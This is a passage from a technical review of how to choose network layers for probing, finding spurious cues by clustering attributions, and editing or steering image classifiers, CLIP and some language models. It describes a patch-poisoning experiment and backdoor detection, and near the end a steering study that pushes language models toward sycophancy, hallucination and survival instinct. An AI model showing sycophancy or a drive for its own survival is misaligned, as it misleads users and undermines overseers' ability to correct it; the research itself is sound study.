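In their experiments on the language model ELMo, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but substantially more selective on the second. The choice of layer can therefore depend on which measure is used. More of the first layer's accuracy may come from the probe's ability to memorise words.

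For an image classifier, one could build a similar control by assigning each class a random "yes" or "no". Suppose a probe for "striped" reaches 90% accuracy at layer 8 and 95% at layer 16, while the control probe reaches 60% and 92%. Layer 16 has the higher raw accuracy, but its selectivity is only 3 points, compared with 30 at layer 8. The layer 16 probe could get nearly all its accuracy by recognising the animals and learning which ones usually have stripes. Class separation makes this problem worse. In a fully collapsed layer, a linear probe could learn any assignment of labels to classes, so for a concept that follows from the class, both probes would reach 100% accuracy and selectivity would be zero.

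That extreme case also shows the limits of selectivity, because the score is zero even though the probe always identifies the concept correctly. The zero means only that the layer offers no advantage for this grouping over a random one. Someone who just wants to detect the concept, in images where it occurs with the same classes as before, may reasonably prefer the more accurate probe.

*On the Performance of Concept Probing* notes that some researchers recommend simple linear probes and others more complex ones. If the aim is to estimate how much information a layer contains, a simple probe may underestimate it, and restricting the probe to improve selectivity defeats the purpose. A complex probe is less suitable for finding where the network has made a concept easy to read, because it can compute too much of the concept itself. Choosing a layer usually serves this second aim, which favours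 a linear probe with a control.

A probe on the raw pixels is another useful baseline. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a linear model could predict concepts from the pixels with 84% accuracy for traffic signs, but only 59% for attributes of ImageNet objects. A probe accuracy of 85% at an early layer would be barely above the baseline for the signs but well above it for the objects.

The choice of test images can stop a probe from using some shortcuts. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* tested probes for the sex of jaguars and polar bears with one individual or one zoo held out from training, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising an animal or enclosure it had seen before. For a concept such as "striped", comparing images within a single class or testing on classes not used to train the probe serves the same purpose.

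## How has clustering been used to find and remove spurious cues?

To train a probe for watermarks, a researcher must already suspect that watermarks matter and have images labelled as with or without them. Clustering can reveal cues that nobody suspected. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, first released in 2019, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) used clustering to find spurious cues in image classifiers, compared the clusters at several layers and edited the networks to remove the cues. The title refers to a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Unlike clusters of classes, each cluster in this work contains images of a single class for which the network's output has a similar explanation.

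### Grouping explanations within a class

The explanations are attribution maps, which score how much each feature contributed to the output. Anders and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of one class and passes it backwards through the network. In its basic form, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

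R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j,

where R_i is the relevance of neuron i and z_ij is its contribution to neuron j in the next layer. The total stays the same at every layer. If the last layer computes the horse score as 3a₁ + a₂, and an image has a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, the score is 7, and a₁ receives 6 of it and a₂ receives 1. Continuing back to the input gives a heatmap over the pixels, while stopping earlier gives one relevance for each coordinate of an activation.

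Unlike class separation, attributions therefore depend on the back part of the network, g, as well as the activation. If g's output doesn't depend on a coordinate, that coordinate gets no relevance, however much it varies between images.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced a way to sort large numbers of attribution maps, called spectral relevance analysis, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. It has four steps:

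1. Compute an attribution map for every image of one class, and usually shrink the maps.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, which produces a graph.
3. Use eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to give each map a few coordinates, so that closely linked maps lie near each other.
4. Cluster the maps, plot them with a method such as t-SNE, and look at the images in each cluster.

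They applied it to an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors (statistics of small image patches), and found four groups of horse images. In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide photographs, it relied on a source tag. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. Cutting the tag out weakened the horse prediction considerably, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

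The method also found a cue that the researchers had missed when they checked heatmaps by hand. A neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding added to make the images square, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied the same kind of analysis to brain scans.

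The original method required a person to judge the number of clusters from each class's eigenvalues, which is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders and colleagues automated this step with a separability score, which they computed by clustering each class's maps several times and averaging a Fisher-type ratio across the clusterings.

To check the score, they inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score agreed well with their judgement of which classes contained a suspicious cue. In the other two groups, agreement was little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained such cues. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect a class, but the score can't be used to rule out a suspicious cue.

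### Why not cluster the activations directly?

Attribution maps take extra work, so Anders and colleagues first tested a method that needs only activations. Tran, Li and Madry (2018) had developed it in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* to find images that an attacker had deliberately mislabelled. For all images with the same label, it computes

outlier score = ((a_i − ā) · u)²,

where a_i is the activation of image i, ā is the mean activation and u is the direction of greatest variance. If the mislabelled images lie far enough from the others relative to the spread within each group, u points roughly from one group to the other, and the score identifies the mislabelled images.

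Anders and colleagues made two versions of CIFAR-10 using a 3 × 3 pixel grey patch. In one version, they added the patch to 10% of all images and relabelled those images "airplane". In the other, they added it to 25% of the real airplanes and left every label correct. They trained a small network on each version and checked whether the outlier score could pick out the images with the patch. The AUC was 1.0 for the mislabelled images but only marginally above 0.5 for the correctly labelled ones.

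They attribute the difference to the patch's role. In a mislabelled photo of a frog, the patch is the only reason to answer "airplane", and it has to outweigh every sign of a frog. In a real airplane photo, the network can use the airplane itself, so the patch may have little influence. The mislabelled images also formed a much larger group. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if the attack affected all classes equally, about 4,500 of the 9,500 images labelled "airplane" showed something else.

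The test shows that the direction of greatest variance can miss a cue that accompanies correct labels. A probe trained with labels might still have found a trace of the patch in the activations. The test also doesn't show how much the second network relied on the patch. Anders and colleagues did not run the attribution method on these two datasets, so the comparison between activations and attributions is indirect.

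They tested the attribution method on handwritten digits instead. For each digit from 0 to 9, they trained a separate network on data in which 20% of the images of that digit had a distinctive colour and all other images were white. They measured how clearly that digit's attribution maps split into two clusters. To measure how much each network relied on colour, they coloured every validation image and recorded the network's accuracy. Accuracy on uncoloured images was 98% to 99%.

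The two measurements agreed for most digits. Separability was high for 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, and the accuracy of the networks for those digits fell below 30% when every image was coloured. The digits 1 and 8 were exceptions. For 1, the attributions split clearly, but the colour confused the network comparatively little. For 8, separability was close to zero, even though the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8.

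The two measurements use different images, which may explain part of the disagreement. Separability compares white 1s with coloured 1s, in which shape and colour both support the right answer. The accuracy test puts the colour on other digits, so shape and colour support different answers. A colour might change how the network recognises a 1 without being strong enough to make it classify a 7 as a 1. This would not explain the result for 8, where the clustering missed a cue that the network used.

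### At which layer did the attributions separate?

Anders and colleagues then tested whether some cues stand out more clearly inside the network than at the input. They took a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, computed attributions at the input (layer 0) and at several layers from 2 to 10, and clustered them into 2 to 32 groups. For each class, they chose the layer with the highest average separability and left out one cluster at a time to find the one whose removal lowered the separability score most, and which had therefore contributed most to it.

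| Class | Layer with the highest separability | What the main clusters contained |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0 (input) | The same digitally rendered laptop lid, from the same angle, with different patterns on it |
| Mountain bike | 0 (input) | Photographs with a grey border and a watermark |
| Swimming trunks | 4 | Two clusters of valid examples, then one of bare male upper bodies |

Anders and colleagues concluded that more complex cues seem to separate best at deeper layers. A border occupies the same pixels in every image, so it is easy to detect at the input. Upper bodies appear in different positions and poses, so the network may need several layers to represent them consistently.

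The result for swimming trunks is weak evidence for this. The two clusters that contributed most to the peak at layer 4 showed ordinary swimming trunks without any spurious cue, and the cluster of upper bodies ranked third out of 32. The peak marks the layer where the explanations for the whole class were most distinct, which is not necessarily the layer where the upper bodies were most distinct. Three classes are also too few to establish a correlation.

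The experiment gives even less evidence about choosing a layer by class separation. At a given layer, all laptops could form one compact cluster far from every other class while their attributions split into several groups. Anders and colleagues did not measure how well the classes separated, so we can't tell whether choosing by class separation would have led to the same layers. They also stopped at layer 10, before the last layers of VGG16, where classes usually separate best.

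### Two ways to remove a cue

Once a person has decided that a cluster shows a spurious cue, its images provide labels for removing that cue. Anders and colleagues call their two methods class artifact compensation. For both, they train a CAV for the cue within a single class and scale it to length 1, which gives v. They then insert a step after layer l that changes each activation a to

a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz,

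where I is the identity matrix and z is a reference point. This is the projection described earlier, in matrix form: it sets the component of a along v to that of z. The two methods differ in their choice of z and in whether they retrain the network.

The augmentative method adds the cue to images of every class, so the cue no longer indicates a particular class. Its reference point z is the average activation of images with the cue. During further training, the inserted step alters a random selection of activations. Only the layers after l can change, because changing the earlier ones might move the cue to a direction other than v. Since cars and dogs now carry the watermark as often as trucks do, the later layers have to learn other ways to recognise a truck.

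The projective method sets z to the average activation of images without the cue and keeps the inserted step permanently. Every image then has the same component along v, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart. The method requires no retraining, but the network never learns to use better features.

For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates and a watermark changes only the second, so v = (0, 1). Clean trucks average (10, 0) and watermarked trucks average (10, 4). The projective method moves a watermarked truck from (9, 5) to (9, 0). The augmentative method moves a clean car from (2, 1) to (2, 4), keeps its label "car", and continues training.

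Researchers can also apply the augmentative method to the images themselves. On the coloured digits, some of the original networks fell to about 10% accuracy when every digit was coloured, and retraining them with the colour added to all classes brought them close to their normal accuracy. On ImageNet, pasting in the cue helped for the jigsaw pattern on puzzles and for large Chinese characters across photographs of cartons, but made almost no difference for a small watermark on garbage trucks.

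### Did the choice of layer affect the repairs?

Anders and colleagues applied the augmentative method at layers 0, 4 and 10 of VGG16. To test it, they added the cue's vector to the activations of all validation images and measured accuracy. Networks retrained with the method did much better than networks retrained without the cue. The best layer depended on the cue. It was the input for the jigsaw pattern and layer 10 for the mannequin heads in photographs of stoles (a kind of shawl).

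The test has an acknowledged weakness: it uses the same vector, v, as the repair, so a network can pass by ignoring v even if v doesn't represent the cue. This seems to have happened with coloured patterns on ocarinas, a type of flute. Adding the vector had little effect on the retrained network, but its heatmaps still highlighted parts of the pattern. Comparing layers is also difficult because each layer has its own vector, and adding one at the input is a different change from adding another at layer 10.

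For the projective method, they therefore first checked whether adding the vector shifted the network's predictions towards the class that normally has the cue. One test used a VGG16 trained to classify skin lesions in images where colourful plasters appeared only next to harmless moles. Before any change, its average probability was 0.97 for the correct class and 0.51 for "mole".

| Layer | Correct class, vector added | Mole, vector added | Correct class, then projected | Mole, then projected |
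|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

Adding the vector at the input made the network less likely to answer "mole", so the vector did not act as evidence of a mole there. The projection still restored most of the original probabilities, because it removes anything added along v, whether or not v is meaningful. The heatmaps for the layer 10 vector marked the plasters precisely, while those for the layer 4 vector also marked some of the moles.

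In heatmaps for ImageNet, the better layer for projection also depended on the cue. Projection removed laptop lids and the borders around mountain bikes more cleanly at layer 4 than at layer 10, but layer 10 was better for mannequin heads and male upper bodies. The attributions of the same classes separated best at earlier layers: the input rather than layer 4 for laptops, and layer 4 rather than layer 10 for swimming trunks. The heatmaps compared only layers 4 and 10, so they could not have shown that the input was best for laptops. The disagreement for swimming trunks is more direct, but it rests on a visual comparison of a few examples.

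In one case, every stole photograph with rounded corners also showed the same person in the same blue stole. Projection at layer 4 removed the influence of the corners, while projection at layer 10 mainly removed the influence of the stole. Because the examples shared both properties, the choice of layer affected which one the edit suppressed.

A vector learned from one class may also fail on others. In a network that classified faces as male or female, Anders and colleagues used only photographs of men to find the vector for shirt collars, because few women in the dataset wore them. In photographs of men, the projection at layer 10 reduced the influence of collars and also of visible ears. It was unreliable in photographs of women, and in one it treated a pearl necklace as a collar. The network's overall accuracy fell.

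### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender tested the projective method under harder conditions, using ResNet-18 networks and small datasets. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the rarest combination of class and cue had only eight training and two validation images. They made two versions of each of these datasets. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class and 2% of the other had the cue. In the asymmetric version, 50% of one class and 2% of the other had it.

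Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies for the four combinations of class and cue. The table gives it in per cent before and after the repair, using correct labels for the cue.

| Task | Spurious cue | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 51.1 → 78.6 | 68.1 → 85.2 |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3 → 65.9 | 59.4 → 65.6 |
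| Blond or not | Gender | 72.7 → 74.4 | 76.2 → 77.1 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | 55.3 → 72.1 | 75.4 → 81.5 |

On the ninth dataset, which shows ovarian follicles, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 76.6%. The method helped on all nine datasets, though barely when the cue was gender. Delzer and Bender also retrained the layers after the projection, so the gains do not come from the projection alone. The mean-difference direction usually worked better as v than the vector from a linear classifier. This fits the earlier finding by Pahde and colleagues that the mean-difference direction lies closer to the true direction.

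A later method in the same family leaves the activations unchanged and retrains the network with a penalty on the squared slope of its output along the concept vector v. With correct labels, it beat projection on eight of the nine datasets, but its results depended heavily on the settings. The most consistent method overall generated altered images in which the cue had changed but the class had not, and added them to the training data. It used no concept vector. Delzer and Bender identified these images with a second network, trained on balanced data, instead of a human expert.

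Finding the cue by clustering was much harder than removing it with known labels. Automatic clustering of the attributions almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender outlined the clusters by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots. Outlining by hand worked almost perfectly for background brightness but failed entirely for gender, where the images often grouped by background colour instead. In one version of the tissue data, the most noticeable group was images with a black bar across them. In the symmetric smiling data, one rare group they identified contained 30 images, only 20% of which belonged there.

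The choice of layer strongly affected both the clustering and the repair. For background brightness, attributions from layer 6 formed clearer clusters than those from layer 12, the last before the output. But projection worked best at layer 1. For the tissue, follicle and smiling data, the clearest clusters usually came from one of the last two layers before the output.

For gender, the most complex cue Delzer and Bender tested, projection worked best at layer 4 in the symmetric version and layer 6 in the asymmetric one, although they had expected complex cues to require a deep layer. In the asymmetric version, projection worked worst at layers 10 to 12. Projection at layer 1 slightly improved the network in the asymmetric version but made it worse in the symmetric one. The best layer therefore differed between the two versions even though the task, cue and architecture were the same.

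They concluded that an educated guess about the layer is unreliable and that a resource-intensive search is unavoidable. But in the asymmetric version, their own search selected layer 1, which had the highest validation accuracy, although layer 6 did best on the test images. The validation set contained only two blond men.

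## What happens when an image classifier is modified at different layers?

The best layers to modify depend on what the change has to fix. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted image classifiers to new data by retraining one block of layers and freezing the rest. Retraining the first block worked best when the images themselves had changed, for example through blur or noise. A middle block worked best when the familiar classes contained new kinds of object, and the last layers worked best when the relation between features and labels had changed.

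Waterbirds belongs to this last group, because the background stops predicting the label. Wang and Lu's results fit the pattern, since their baseline of retraining only the final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 89.8%. But when they edited activations on the same dataset, the best edits were usually in roughly the first 60% of the network. The best layer for retraining weights may therefore be a poor choice for editing activations.

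### When it is too late to remove a cue

Wang and Lu applied their masked replacement at one layer at a time, to test how deep in a network one can still undo the effect of a visual cue by editing only the positions that the cue occupied. They computed two numbers per layer. Withdrawability compares the effect of the edit with the effect of removing the cue from the image:

W = (score with cue − score after the edit) / (score with cue − score without cue),

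where the score is that of the class the network originally predicted. Locality, L, is the share of the total difference between the activations with and without the cue that still lies at the cue's original positions.

Suppose removing a water background from an image lowers the "water bird" score from 8 to 5. An edit at layer 6 that lowers the score to 5.6 accounts for 2.4 of those 3 points, so W = 2.4/3 = 0.8. The same edit at layer 10 lowers the score only to 7.7, so W = 0.1. By layer 10, the other positions carry enough of the background's influence to keep the score near 8 after the edit.

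In most images locality fell first, while withdrawability stayed high for some layers before it collapsed. Wang and Lu define lock-in as the first layer where withdrawability drops below a threshold and stays there for a set number of layers. To choose a layer for the edit, they look only at layers before lock-in and take the one with the highest

ρ = (1 − L) × W.

If L is 0.4 and W is 0.8 at layer 6, the score there is (1 − 0.4) × 0.8 = 0.48. At the input, L and W are both 1, so the score is 0 and the method never chooses the input. The score favours layers where the cue has already spread because, Wang and Lu argue, very early edits can disrupt useful processing.

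The experiments used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, where both the scene and an accompanying object are spurious cues. The table gives the median lock-in depth as a share of the network, how often the best edit came before lock-in, and the worst-group accuracy of the best edit before lock-in minus that of the best edit after it.

| Dataset and network | Lock-in depth | Best edit before lock-in | Advantage in accuracy |
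|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 61% | 88.2% of images | 7.4 points |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 57% | 91.0% | 8.6 points |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 66% | 83.4% | 6.1 points |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 62% | 86.7% | 7.0 points |

About 60% of the layers precede lock-in, so the observed 83% to 91% is well above what picking layers at random would give. This is unsurprising, since lock-in is defined as the point where replacing these positions stops working. Some late collapse is inevitable in the vision transformer. Such models normally compute their output from the global token, which the edit doesn't directly change, so changing the image patches after the last exchange between tokens can't affect the output.

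Lock-in also applies only to edits at the cue's original positions. An edit that acts on all positions, such as the projections of Anders and colleagues, might still work after lock-in.

When the classifier is in use, there is no cue-free copy of the image to take activations from, so Wang and Lu trained two small networks. One predicts the best layer from the image and the cue's position, and the other fills in the cue's positions from their surroundings. They call this Evidence Reset. To isolate the effect of the layer, they kept the second network the same and varied how they chose the layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over both datasets and both classifiers.

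| Choice of layer | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 79.7% |
| Best fixed layer on validation images | 82.7% |
| Predicted for each image from W alone | 83.8% |
| Predicted for each image from ρ | 85.6% |
| Layer with the highest ρ, computed with the cue-free image | 87.0% |

Choosing a layer for each image improved on the best fixed layer by about as much as the best fixed layer improved on a random layer. The second network also learned from the class labels, so it could have improved accuracy without removing the cue, but training it without the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. On Waterbirds, removing the cue from the image itself gave 85.7%, compared with 93.8% for Evidence Reset. Evidence Reset still requires someone to mark where the cue is in every image, which is impossible when the cue covers the whole image, as a colour cast does.

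### Suppressing features at every layer of CLIP

A cue's position matters less if one can find a feature that represents it. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, looked for such features in all 12 layers of the image half of CLIP, numbered 0 to 11. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the class name whose text vector points in the direction most similar to the image's vector. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of relatively few directions from a large learned dictionary:

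h(x) ≈ b + Σ fⱼ(x) nⱼ,

where nⱼ is the direction of feature j, fⱼ(x) is its strength in image x, and b is a constant vector. The dictionaries had 49,152 features for activations of 768 numbers.

To measure how precisely a feature controls the output, Joseph and colleagues set its strength to a very high value, 150, and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A feature's steerability is the mean squared change in probability, summed over the words. If a feature moves all the probability evenly onto n words that were unlikely before, its steerability is about n × (1/n)² = 1/n. They call a feature steerable if its steerability exceeds 0.1, which in this example means that n is less than about ten.

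Of 12,000 features sampled from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100 of these sent all the probability to a single word. In the deeper layers, typically 10% to 15% of features were steerable. Joseph and colleagues give no share for the early layers, so these figures don't show whether late layers are easier to steer. The measure also doesn't account for meaning, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally can score as well as one that promotes two kinds of aircraft.

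A second experiment compares all the layers. Joseph and colleagues suppressed features for blond hair while CLIP classified CelebA faces as male or female, and features for the background while it classified Waterbirds. At each layer, they set to zero the features that were more active in images with the cue, by a margin they tuned on validation images. They tuned it either for both overall and worst-group accuracy (the strict rule) or with the worst group first, letting accuracy in other groups fall by up to four points (the relaxed rule). The table gives worst-group accuracy for the best autoencoder at each layer, in per cent. Without edits, worst-group accuracy was 77.8% on CelebA and 22.4% on Waterbirds.

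| Layer | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4 | 81.7 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.4 | 30.8 |
| 2 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| 3 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 24.1 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 23.2 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.7 | 36.6 |
| 6 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 22.4 | 33.2 |
| 7 | 81.1 | 84.4 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| 8 | 81.1 | 85.6 | 22.4 | 24.9 |
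| 9 | 79.4 | 86.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 80.0 | 83.9 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 11 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 22.4 | 23.8 |

Under both rules, the best layer for backgrounds was earlier than the best layer for blond hair. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to isolate early, before they mix with other features, and localised features such as hair are easier to isolate later. Two cues are too few to test this explanation.

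Some of the differences between layers are also tiny. The CelebA percentages are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the worst group contains 180 images. If so, the best layers under the strict rule classified six more of these images correctly than the unedited model, and only one more than layer 11 did. The relaxed results for Waterbirds vary more, but they rise and fall between neighbouring layers, so they are better evidence that a broad range of layers is useful than that layer 5 is the best choice.

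The best layer also depended on whether the method suppressed the autoencoder's features or CLIP's original neurons. When the relaxed rule was applied to the neurons, CelebA accuracy peaked at layer 1, at 80.6%. On Waterbirds, suppressing neurons didn't help at any layer.

Joseph and colleagues also used the last layer to defend CLIP against misleading text in images, such as the word "tiger" written across a photograph of something else. Suppressing 495 features in that layer raised accuracy on one test set from 54% to 79%. They didn't try other layers for this task, so we don't know whether another would work better.

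### Steering several layers at once

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, also used sparse autoencoders on CLIP, but to improve its accuracy in general and without naming any concept. Their method finds the features active in an image, amplifies all of them by the same factor, and adds the resulting change to the global token. They show that this amounts to

h′ = h + α(h − b) + αε,

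where b is approximately the average activation, ε is the autoencoder's reconstruction error and α sets the strength. The edit moves each image further from the average, and then the method restores the vector's original length.

On CIFAR-100, with a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, they compared steering the last layer alone with steering the last two or three layers together:

| Layers steered | Accuracy |
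|---|---|
| None | 63.96% |
| 12 | 68.08% |
| 11 and 12 | 65.72% |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 59.36% |

These results don't show that later layers are better, because the experiment added layers and never steered layer 10 or 11 alone. Either of them might have matched layer 12. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that steering more layers did worse because the changes compound as they pass through the network. Another possible cause is that the autoencoder for layer 12 was trained on unedited activations, and steering layer 11 gives it inputs unlike those. Intervening at many layers is not always harmful, however. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the global token with its reconstruction, without amplifying anything, accuracy on the same dataset and model was 64.05% with replacement at every layer and 63.42% with replacement at the last layer only.

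The formula also has a consequence for measures of class separation. Without the error term, it can be written as

h′ = b + (1 + α)(h − b),

which enlarges the whole cloud of activations around b by the same factor. Such a change leaves the silhouette and the Fisher ratio exactly as they were. Accuracy can still rise, because CLIP compares the directions of vectors from the origin, and enlarging the cloud around another point changes those directions. The benefit of this edit therefore depends on where the activations lie relative to the origin, which neither measure takes into account.

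### The same activations before and after retraining

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted doctors and other users to be able to correct a classifier by telling it which concepts an image contains. Their method trains a probe for the concepts at one layer and then searches for a new activation z′ that minimises

λ × (the probe's error on the corrected concepts) + (the distance between z′ and the original activation).

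A larger λ gives more weight to matching the corrected concepts and less to staying close to the original activation. The remaining layers then compute a new prediction from z′. Laguna and colleagues define a network's intervenability as the average reduction in its prediction error after such corrections.

Supplying the correct concept labels through the edit improved the predictions of ordinary classifiers on animal photographs and CIFAR-10, but not on chest X-rays. The X-ray network's task was to decide whether a radiograph showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 labels such as fracture or pneumonia. A probe could read these concepts to some extent, with an average AUC of 0.74, but Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not rely strongly on them. They edited only the second fully connected layer after the ResNet-18, so the failure could also be specific to that layer.

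They then retrained only the layers after the edited one to make corrections effective. After the retraining, corrections clearly improved the predictions, by more than in a network built around the concepts from the start. This is close to a controlled test of the earlier point that networks with the same front part, h, but different back parts, g, can respond differently to an edit. The same kind of edit failed before the retraining and worked after it, although class separation and the information available to a probe had not changed, so no measure computed only from the activations and their labels could have predicted the difference.

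### Choosing a layer by the severity of the error

Mistaking a dog for an elephant suggests that a classifier got a general property wrong, while mistaking it for a cat suggests a problem with finer details. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, built classifiers that can be corrected at either level. They start from a table of each class's attributes and arrange sets of attributes in a hierarchy called a formal concept lattice. For example, the set "animal, vertebrate" applies to dogs, cats and tigers, and adding "feline" narrows it to cats and tigers. During training, earlier blocks of the network learn to predict more general sets and later blocks learn to predict more specific ones.

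Vemuri and colleagues use class clusters to decide which block should learn each level of the lattice. At each block, they run k-means with as many clusters as there are classes and calculate the average number of different classes per cluster. For each level, they calculate the average number of classes that share an attribute set. They then assign the level to the earliest block whose average is no higher than the level's. For example, if clusters contain an average of 12 classes at block 2, 5 at block 3 and 2 at block 4, a level whose attribute sets apply to 6 classes on average goes to block 3.

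On ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, training concepts at blocks 3 and 4 gave 91.92% accuracy, compared with 90.69% for blocks 2 and 4. This is modest evidence that cluster structure can help decide where to train a concept. It doesn't establish that the same clusters would show where to edit a network that has already learned its features without concept training.

To correct an error, Vemuri and colleagues check how far into the network the true class remains among the likely classes. If it drops out at an early stage, they change attributes at that stage. If it remains until the end, they change the more specific attributes at the last stage. On four random sets of misclassified ImageNet100 images, this corrected more errors than always changing attributes at the last stage.

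The edits change attributes predicted in side branches, whereas steering changes the main network's activations. In the model's equations, each selected block feeds a side branch that predicts attributes and then classes, and each branch's class scores scale those of the next. Correcting an early attribute can thus restore a class that the model had ruled out. The result supports matching the correction to the error in networks built this way, but it is only indirect evidence about ordinary classifiers.

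### Were the best layers also the best separated?

None of these studies measured class separation at every layer and checked whether the layer that separated classes best was also the best one to edit. Vemuri and colleagues came closest, but they used clusters to place concepts during training and chose where to intervene based on the severity of each error.

Results from different studies suggest roughly what such a test might find. In Doimo's ResNet152, clusters for individual classes emerged only from around layer 140, 92% of the way through the network. In Wang and Lu's ResNet-50s, removing a cue at its original position usually stopped working 61% to 66% of the way through. If classes separate as late in those ResNet-50s, the layer with the best class separation would usually be too late for this kind of edit.

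The gap is smaller for vision transformers. Doimo found that clusters began to match the classes at block 13 of 24, or 54% of the way through, close to the lock-in depths of 57% and 62%. But class separation usually keeps improving after the first clusters appear, so it would probably still peak after lock-in. These comparisons combine networks trained on different images and classes, and they apply only to edits confined to a cue's original position. There isn't enough evidence to make even a rough comparison for suppressing features or steering the global token.

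## How well does class separation predict the best layer to modify?

Researchers have compared separation with the effects of edits layer by layer in language models, speech models, and multimodal models, which also accept images or sound. The "classes" in these tests are usually two contrasting sets of inputs, such as true and false answers or recordings of male and female speakers, so the results concern the separation of concepts rather than of an image classifier's classes. Huang and Chang compared reading and editing in a vision transformer, but they read the number of objects rather than a classifier's classes.

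In some studies, the layer with the best class separation was the best layer to steer, or close to it. In others, steering that layer worked no better than steering one picked at random.

### Tests in which separation found a good layer

Hundia and colleagues ran the most direct test. They steered three language models towards five behaviours: sycophancy (agreeing with the user), hallucination (making up facts), corrigibility (accepting correction), survival instinct, and a preference for small immediate rewards over larger later ones. The models answered multiple-choice questions in which one answer matched the behaviour. For each behaviour, the researchers used 300 training questions to compute d′, the separation along the mean-difference direction, at each of 22 layers. They then compared the layer with the highest d′ to the best layer in a full sweep:

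share of gain recovered = (score at chosen layer − score without steering) / (score at best layer − score without steering),

where the score is the share of answers that match the behaviour. Across the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the median share was 83%. When they tried the three layers with the highest d′ and kept the one that worked best on validation questions, the median rose to 97%. The first method takes five steered runs, one for each strength, and the second takes 15. The full sweep takes 110.

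Individual results varied widely around that median. Judging by the scores, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved the best layer's full gain in five of the 15 cases and less than two thirds of it in another five. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the best layer raised the score from 36% to 80%, but steering at the highest-d′ layer raised it only to 48%. For sycophancy in the same model, steering at the highest-d′ layer lowered the score from 86% to 82%, although even the best layer added only two points. Each test set had 50 questions, so one answer changes the score by two points.

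The design also made it easier to choose a good layer with d′. The sweep covered only layers 10 to 31, because earlier work had found steering weak outside the middle of the network, so d′ was not needed to rule out the earliest layers. More importantly, Hundia and colleagues did not compare d′ with a random choice or a fixed middle layer. If steering works fairly well at most of the 22 layers, almost any rule for choosing a layer will recover much of the gain.

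In a second experiment, the models wrote free text, and another language model scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour. A free-text response has many tokens, so the experimenter has to choose which activations to use for the steering vector and for d′. The table gives the median share of the gain recovered for three of these choices.

| Activations used | Layer with the highest d′ | Best of the top three layers |
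|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The last token of the response also produced the weakest steering overall. For hallucination in Gemma-2-9B, vectors from that token had no effect at the layer with the highest d′, while steering at the best layer raised the score from 0.24 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. How useful d′ is therefore depends on how well the chosen activations represent the behaviour.

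*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* reports an even closer match. It contrasts reasoning steps that make progress with steps that don't, as labeled by another language model. In four Qwen3 models, the probe's AUC on held-out steps peaked at about 70%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the network's depth. Steering each model worked best at the same depth as its probe's peak, measured by how often the model solved a problem at least once in four attempts.

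Four matches are unlikely to be pure chance, but the study compared depths on a coarse grid, and all four models belong to one family. The best depths were also so close together that always steering at 70% would have missed the best depth by at most about ten percentage points in any model. The result supports choosing by AUC, but it doesn't show that AUC is much better than that fixed rule.

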